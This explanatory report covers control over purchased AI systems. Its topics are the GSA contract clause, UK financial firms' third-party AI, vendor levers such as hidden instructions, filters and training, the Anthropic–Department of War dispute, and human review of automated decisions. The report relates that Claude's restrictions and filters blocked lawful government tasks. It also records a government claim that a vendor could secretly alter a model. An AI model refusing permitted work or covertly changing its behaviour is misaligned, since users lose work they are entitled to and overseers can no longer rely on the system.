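The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use. In autumn 2026 it issued clause 552.239-7001 for contracts that involve large language models. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's normal regulations that can apply before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Officials may add it to existing contracts but don't have to. GSA was also due to add it to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

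The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. Federal agencies can therefore avoid the problem facing cities that accept a vendor's terms unchanged. The clause also gives the government several rights over a model in use.

| What the buyer needs | What the clause provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| To see how the model behaves | The government may run automated assessments | Agencies need staff who can design them |
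| To learn of changes | Notice within seven days of a material change for the worse | The contractor first decides what is material |
| To stop | The government may suspend use at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |
| To leave | The contractor bears decommissioning costs if the government ends the contract for cause | It pays at most 25% of the order's value |

The notice term would have done little for the invented welfare agency. It covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. The vendor's engineers saw normal error rates, so they might honestly have concluded they had nothing to report. Even prompt notice could have come a week after the update, when the software had already stopped 500 more payments than usual. The exit-cost term is also weak. It caps what the contractor would owe on a $2 million order at $500,000, and the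 contractor would owe anything only if the government had a good enough reason to end the contract.

The clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. A fraud score built with older statistical methods would fall outside it, even if it stopped many payments. The language model that reads claimants' payslips might bring the hypothetical system within the clause, but the threshold of 70 is in a separate component.

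These rights also serve the government's purposes, which may differ from the public's. The government may assess a model for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Federal terms can also change with the administration. Johnson and colleagues note that the Trump administration revoked rules issued under President Biden for agencies' use of AI.

### Do large buyers get better terms?

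One could object that all this describes only weak or inattentive buyers. A federal government or a large bank can hire good lawyers, and few vendors want to lose such a customer.

GSA's experience partly supports the objection. Its June draft would have let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows suspension at any time. A small city would struggle to win that power. But vendors also won several concessions. An early draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", close to the "any lawful use" that the Pentagon has demanded of AI companies. GSA had dropped this licence by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped the contractor's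 exit costs, and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could end a contract for cause.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had serious objections to the June draft. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data, and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Some of these changes are sensible, and a buyer that demands impossible terms may get fewer bidders. But if one of the world's largest customers has to make concessions on documentation and exit, smaller ones can expect to get less. Zava recommends copying the clause's structure but warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. It is also too early to know whether agencies will use their rights under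 the clause.

British financial firms offer a better test, because many are wealthy and their regulator already tells them what to demand from suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, roughly those that matter most to the business, the third-party share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

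Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 77% of firms reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed internally, but only 24% said the same of third-party AI. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. If the same firms answered both questions, a few must have reported deep knowledge and relied on the vendor too. And 54% of respondents had difficulty applying their usual methods of managing model risk to vendors' models.

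Third parties' share of highly material systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026, but firms rated fewer of their systems as highly material, about 7% compared with 16%. Highly material third-party systems therefore fell from about 5.6% of all reported systems to about 3.7%. Wraight reports that firms had more highly material systems in total than two years earlier, so the number from third parties must have risen by roughly half or more. The figures also imply that third parties supplied about 38% of the less important systems in 2026, well below their 53% share of the highly material ones. In 2024 the two shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 35%.

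Two features of the survey weaken that conclusion. The regulators cautioned that changes in the survey's respondents and scope limit comparisons between years. Ten firms also accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so a few of them could shift the totals by classifying their software differently.

A survey of this kind records what firms say about themselves, and doesn't test whether a bank with "deep knowledge" could predict the effect of an update, or whether one without it could switch a system off in time. Relying on a vendor's assurance isn't proof of a problem. Airlines rely on manufacturers' assurances about engines, but an aviation authority has also tested the designs. The firms' own monitoring may be more worrying. DIGIT reports that 94% of those completing the full survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Banks may have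 negotiated the inspection rights their regulator requires without having staff who use them.

A buyer's size also helps less when there are few suppliers. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A bank can threaten to leave one, but it would probably have to move to another of the three. The British authorities have responded partly by arranging to supervise four such companies directly.

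Smaller buyers can gain some influence by acting together. The GovAI Coalition's shared terms save cities from drafting their own, and a vendor that faces the same demand from fifty cities has more reason to accept it. Under cooperative purchasing, one state negotiates a contract and others adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms, so if the first state forgets to ask for logs, every government that joins the contract goes without them too.

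## What can a vendor change or stop once its AI is in use?

A contract sets out what a vendor may do to an AI system after the sale, but the vendor's actual control depends mostly on how it built the model and whose computers run it. In the invented welfare agency example, the vendor could replace the scoring model overnight because the software ran on the vendor's servers. If the agency had run its own copy, the vendor would have had to send the new version and wait for the agency to install it.

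### The vendor's means of control

A vendor influences a language model most deeply during training, when engineers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until it tends to respond as they want. Anthropic has blocked its Claude models from some tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit appeals court on the company's dispute with the US military. Restrictions learned in training are part of the weights, so they work even when the model runs on a computer the vendor can't reach. But training is imprecise, and models sometimes behave in ways the vendor didn't intend.

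A vendor can also train a new version to replace an old one. If the vendor hosts the model, it can retire the old version, and customers have to switch even if they haven't finished testing the new one.

Vendors can also change a model's behavior without further training, by adding instructions that the model receives before the user's text and that the user never sees. In the welfare example, one added sentence could instruct the language model to report any gap between payslips as suspicious. An engineer could insert or delete that sentence in minutes, and the agency would notice only a change in the flags.

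Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers. They can block a request or send it to a different model, which may answer less well. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect some uses in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, where restrictions meant for the general public unintentionally blocked some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

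Usage terms prohibit certain uses, but they have little force unless the vendor can find out about a breach. A vendor that hosts the model can look for breaches and suspend the customer's account. Suspension is fast, but it stops the permitted uses along with the forbidden one.

### Three ways to run a model

The vendor may host the model, or the customer may run a copy inside its own systems. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can download, run and retrain it. For each case, the table shows whether the vendor can see, change and stop the system in time.

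| Arrangement | See | Change | Stop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor hosts the model | Requests and answers, unless the contract forbids it | Instructions, filters and model version | Suspend the account or retire the model | Minutes |
| Customer runs a copy | Only what the customer shares | Only by supplying a new version | Withhold future versions | Weeks to months |
| Open-weight model | Nothing, unless users report it | Only by publishing a new version | Sue over a breach of the licence | Months to years, if at all |

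The middle row applies only if the vendor has kept no remote connection. Software on a customer's own machines can still need a licence key that expires, or send data back to the vendor, so the customer has to check for both.

Running its own copy would have let the welfare agency test the bad update first and keep the old version. But testing before installation also delays repairs. If the installed version were wrongly stopping 500 payments a week and a fix were ready, a vendor that hosted the system could install it that night. If the agency took three weeks to test and approve the fix, another 1,500 people would lose payments.

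Open weights give the customer the most control on paper. The agency could keep an old version for as long as it liked, log everything and retrain the model on its own cases. It would need engineers and computers for this. If it hired a contractor instead, the contractor would hold much of the control that the vendor had lost. The effects of the original developer's training choices would also remain in the weights until somebody found them and trained them out.

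### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage terms for defence work were looser than the commercial ones. For example, they permitted offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack and launch the strike.

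In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

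By then the department had other complaints. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

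Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

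### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that it had no access to Claude and no "kill switch" once the military had deployed the model, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

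The evidence in the California case supports Anthropic's position that it cannot see prompts, alter its model or shut it down after supplying it to the department or a main contractor. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring software can't intervene. Cloud companies and the department test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered nothing to rebut this evidence and backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a way to access the model once it was in use.

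Without access, Anthropic also couldn't check whether the military respected its two limits. It could refuse to sign a contract that left them out, and it could object if a contractor, a journalist or the department itself revealed a breach. But it couldn't enforce the limits, because it could neither detect a breach itself nor block one.

Anthropic had no means of stopping Claude during an operation, but every few months it could influence which tasks the next version would carry out or refuse. The appeals judges answered the kill-switch argument by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones from their developer. It can test each version, but tests cover only a sample of the situations in which soldiers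 might use it.

### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. The older statute, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for instance to deny its function.

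The California court ruled for Anthropic under the older statute on 27 August. It held that the company did not fit the definition, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its public statements, and that officials should have given it a hearing first. The government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. The military had used Claude under the same restrictions for two years, had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and had praised the product. The court also found that the statute gave Hegseth no power to bar contractors from all business with the company. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had told the court that the formal designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work.

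On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it more than once from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

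The Act requires officials to consider less intrusive measures. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude by every main contractor. Even if Hegseth was wrong to skip advance notice, the error was harmless, because Anthropic later received the evidence, responded to it and lost.

Some of the majority's evidence looks weaker in light of the California record. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited refusals by the CDC's commercial version of Claude, which had filters and limits that Claude Gov lacked. Those refusals show that Anthropic's restrictions can stop lawful government work, but they are poor evidence of how the military's version would behave.

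Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage", and she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related argument that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

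The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the narrower definition. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only after contract talks failed. The California court gave more weight to what officials said when they acted, including Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

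The government weakened the purely contractual explanation when it told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract said. The court took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms would not have protected the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the designation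 under the 2018 Act remains in force.

### Excluding a vendor and directing a model

The Department of War showed that it could exclude a vendor by cancelling contracts, removing Claude from its networks and barring contractors from using it in military work. None of these powers let officials predict how Claude would behave in an untested situation or make it perform a task it refused.

Changing supplier doesn't fully solve this, because a new contract can give the military wider permission to use a model without giving its engineers more ability to understand or change it. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so the department could get a model on other terms, but OpenAI also trains its own models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical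 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao using the same phrase at the appeal hearing.

Ending the relationship was also slow. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. But in April the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports cited by the California court.

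A government can sometimes force a vendor to shut down a model, which is a far stronger power than dropping the vendor as a supplier. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), a sharply critical commentary. But the government had to act through the company, and shutting down a model doesn't make it do what officials want.

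The Defense Production Act might have come closer to letting the government direct Anthropic. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it. An order to supply Claude without contractual limits would have removed the usage terms at once. But Anthropic's engineers would probably have had to train a different model to remove a restriction that Claude had learned in training. The department could do that work itself with an open-weight model if it had the staff and could find a model good enough for the job.

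### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Elected governments have a strong claim to decide how their militaries use AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse money for a weapon, but the public can't vote out a company's board. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage. A commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's lawyers. A vendor could also add more limits. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). People who approve of Anthropic's limits might object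 if another vendor refused to let its software help defend an ally.

One argument for letting a supplier refuse is that officials are the first to decide what is "lawful", and if the work is classified, a court may review their decision years later or never. Mass surveillance once required thousands of people to read files and follow suspects, and some of them could refuse or tell a newspaper. Software removes most of those people, and a supplier's refusal restores one point at which somebody outside the government can say no. The supplier may also know better than its customer when a model fails, as Amodei argued about autonomous weapons. FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, argues in a brief with other groups that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices in designing Claude's safeguards.

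A private company's refusal is an unreliable check on the state, though. It prevents a dangerous use only if the other capable suppliers also refuse. A company can abandon its limits under commercial pressure, and Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Companies are also not accountable to any public forum for the limits they set.

The two principles conflict less when a vendor sells its AI than when the government uses it. If a vendor openly refuses to sell for a particular purpose, the government loses one supplier but can still decide for itself. It can buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress for a new law. If the vendor hides a restriction in training, or expects the government to phone it for an exception, it takes part in the operational decision. Henderson's reading of the law preserves this distinction because it depends on whether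 there was deception. Under the majority's reading, an openly stated restriction can justify exclusion as readily as a hidden one, so vendors have less reason to tell the government about their limits.

### Who decides what an agent does?

Two conceptual papers from 2026 extend the question to AI agents. They compare arrangements and propose explanations, but they don't measure who controls agents in practice.

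In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks whether model providers or deployers should have final authority over an agent's actions. Like Reed and colleagues, Wang notes that providers know their models best but not how each customer uses them. Providers also don't bear most of the consequences of a wrong decision, a danger Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang proposes dividing the authority, so that providers could restrict what their models do and delay the release of dangerous ones, while the deployer decides whether a specific action goes ahead. Comparing public frameworks, Wang finds the EU the most inclined to rely on providers, though even EU law gives deployers duties of their own.

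Wang proposes a separate record for each important action, covering the check on whether the agent may attempt it, the assumptions, the approval and the outcome. If an AI agent tried to stop a benefit payment, the agency rather than the model's provider would approve the step and keep the evidence, whichever vendor's software the agent used. Wang works for a company and the paper promotes this scheme, so the paper's favourable comparison with other approaches needs independent testing.

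The argument works best for a business that bears the losses from its own mistakes. A welfare agency may face complaints and lawsuits if an agent wrongly stops a payment, but the claimant loses the rent money. In war or surveillance, the people who suffer most from a mistake may have no relationship with the deployer at all. Bearing some of the consequences is therefore a weak reason to trust a public body with final authority. The body also needs to be accountable to the people affected.

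The Pentagon dispute could also start again under Wang's division. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, a provider could call its refusal to allow that use a restriction on what the model can do, while a general could call it interference with a specific military action. Technical knowledge gives a provider a weaker claim to restrict mass surveillance, because Amodei's objection to it was partly about values and the state of the law.

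Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, look at another company in the chain, the one whose software, which they call an orchestrator, routes work between tools. For example, a caseworker might ask a general assistant to check this week's claims, and the assistant might choose one program to read payslips and another to score fraud. The orchestrator's owner controls which tools it finds, how it ranks them and which it uses by default. The owner could start sending claims to its own fraud tool, which would have much the same effect as the vendor's overnight update, even though no vendor had changed a model.

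The agency would still have to answer for the result. Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the place where users start and direct work from the place where somebody reviews it, signs it off and takes responsibility. An orchestrator can take over the first without taking on any of the second. They also describe "rule debt", which builds up as an organisation's rules move out of its formal systems and into instructions for agents. If a caseworker tells the assistant to refer everyone with three employers for investigation, the agency has a new policy on casual workers. The instruction may have no official owner, version history or test results, and other offices may have written different instructions.

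The theory also predicts that orchestrators will gain less control over tools that are hard to replace. An orchestrator can easily swap a tool if the customer can check its output with little effort and pass responsibility for it to somebody else, as is often the case with extracting figures from documents. An audit opinion is much harder to replace because somebody has to keep the evidence, review it and sign. Firms that provide the evidence and review along with the answer should therefore keep more of their independence.

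Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their seven propositions with cases such as law and clinical decision support, but have not tested the propositions. Researchers could start testing them by recording how often orchestrators change the tools behind a task, and whether customers can tell afterwards which tool handled which case. An agency that couldn't tell which tool handled a case would have trouble working out which vendor to complain to.

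## Does human review return the decision to someone accountable?

When a vendor's software shapes a decision about someone, the usual legal safeguard is a person who can check the result. In the invented welfare agency, the caseworker who investigates a flag can call the claimant, learn that two of the short jobs were for the same employer, restore the payment and explain the outcome to a judge. When caseworkers use that power, part of the decision returns from the vendor's engineers to an official who answers to the public. But if they only confirm the flags, an official signs the file while the engineers' threshold still determines who gets paid.

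### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), sets out the three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

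The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to involve a person in name only. A company that puts an employee between the score and the outcome can argue that the article doesn't apply, however little the employee does.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system recommends. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 14 does not yet apply to uses such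 as welfare. For AI covered by the EU's product safety laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives a later starting date of 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't hire them or decide how many cases each one gets. A welfare agency could buy software with a clear display and a working stop button, then give its caseworkers too little time to use either.

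### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency can answer critics of an error-prone system by pointing to the human reviewer instead of fixing the errors. Green warns that this gives a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability, partly because the blame can fall on front-line staff.

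Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. It could not adopt the tool until the public had a chance to examine and approve that justification.

A Dutch public register of government algorithms contains the kind of reassurance that worries Green. Its entry for Avola, software used in benefits decisions, emphasises that the software decides nothing automatically and that caseworkers have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel obliged to accept output that they and their managers regard as objective. The paper describes ways the safeguard could fail but doesn't measure whether Avola's caseworkers defer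 to the software. Green's second criticism depends on the first, so the argument needs evidence about how reviewers behave.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

Early experiments had mixed results. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, participants judged criminal defendants with or without an algorithmic risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that the score made their predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the same study found no gain in accuracy. Both describe racial disparities in how people used the score. In another 2019 experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

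The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already viewed AI favourably. Officials who must justify any departure from a score in writing, as some judges must, face the same kind of extra effort.

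*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched to follow incorrect advice. The rates were low, at 9.0% and 3.9% in the two groups. But these participants had formed a view before they saw the advice, whereas a caseworker who opens a flagged file knows from the start that the software flagged it as suspicious. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook problems that the software doesn't flag.

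Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little reason to be careful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and often had no knowledge of the subject. The studies in which experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

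These results suggest that laboratory experiments overstate how readily an experienced caseworker would accept a bad flag. But the survey's explanation is that participants had no incentive to check, and a caseworker with a daily quota may have little incentive either.

Judges also override algorithms fairly often. In one trial covered by *Man and machine*, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several recent studies report frequent overrides. But an override can make a decision worse. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing found that the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. A high override rate therefore shows that reviewers use their discretion, but not that they use it well.

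Green's claim that people cannot perform oversight is too strong if it applies to every reviewer in every setting. It is a much better criticism of policies that require a reviewer but never check what the reviewer achieves.

### 3.5 minutes a case

Even a careful reviewer needs time. Suppose software flags 1,200 cases a day and an agency has ten reviewers with seven working hours each. Together they have 4,200 minutes, or 3.5 minutes a case if they do nothing else. That may be enough to read a short form, but not to ask an employer about a missing payslip. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the team can complete 210 cases a day, and reviewing all 1,200 would take 58 people.

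The agency could have its reviewers spend less time on simple cases. If they settled 1,000 simple cases in one minute each, they would have 3,200 minutes for the other 200, or 16 minutes a case. But they would have to recognise the simple cases within a minute. The quickest way is to look at the software's score, which would mean relying on the system they are supposed to check.

The vendor also influences how long reviewers have for each case, because its software determines the number of flags. In the welfare agency, the overnight update raised weekly flags from 400 to 900. If ten reviewers each spent 35 hours a week on them, the average time available fell from 52.5 minutes a case to about 23, although nobody at the agency had decided to shorten the reviews.

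### What happened at Cigna

Review was much faster at Cigna, a US health insurer. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined the company's internal records and interviewed former employees about a system called PXDX. Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. PXDX was much simpler than a machine learning model, but its doctors had the same role as the caseworkers who review a fraud score.

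Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 3.5 minutes a case, the same denials would have taken 17,500 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

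Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Cigna refused one patient, himself a doctor, coverage for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer found the test justified seven months after the patient had taken it, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The former executive who developed PXDX said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors. A good list could have produced correct decisions, so the review times don't prove that most of the denials were wrong. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim without opening the patient's file can't correct the list when it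 is wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In March 2025, a judge rejected that argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge found that Cigna's reading contradicted the plain language of the plan because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only doctors and other qualified health professionals to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. The judge wrote that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even provide oversight.

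The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and for that purpose largely assumed that the patients' allegations were true. Three of the six patients couldn't challenge Cigna's use of PXDX, because the company gave evidence that the system hadn't handled their claims and they offered nothing to contradict it.

The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and a second class action over PXDX was under way in Connecticut. The patients had not yet filed their main argument for representing everyone affected. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials ProPublica counted.

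### Who counts as the decider?

European courts have also looked beyond the person who formally takes the decision. The 2023 Court of Justice case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

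That division of labour left the applicant with nobody who could explain the refusal. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but denied making a decision, while the lender made the decision but generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

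The ruling made the scoring company itself a decision-maker. SCHUFA could produce such scores only under one of the three exceptions, and it had to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. A score that largely settled the outcome would still count as a decision even if a bank employee looked at the application afterwards.

The ruling's reach depends on that condition. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A lender that could show it often approved people with low scores would have a better argument that the score was only advice. The ruling also concerned a company that was responsible in its own right for how it used personal data. The welfare agency's vendor scores claims on the agency's behalf, so the agency would probably remain the decider. But the flag itself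 stops the payment, so the agency could hardly call it mere preparation for a caseworker's decision.

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human review by people who worked for the company using the software. Drivers had brought cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some wanted to know what data the companies held about them, and four had lost their Uber accounts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the court counted several of the companies' decisions as automated, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic of these decisions and to meaningful human review if they objected.

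Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, the court found on the facts that these reviews were "only a symbolic act". The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of an Uber case reports the opposite finding, that all the deactivations involved meaningful human intervention. That summary may describe the earlier judgment that the drivers appealed, but it shows how much the outcome depends on a court's view of what the reviewers did.

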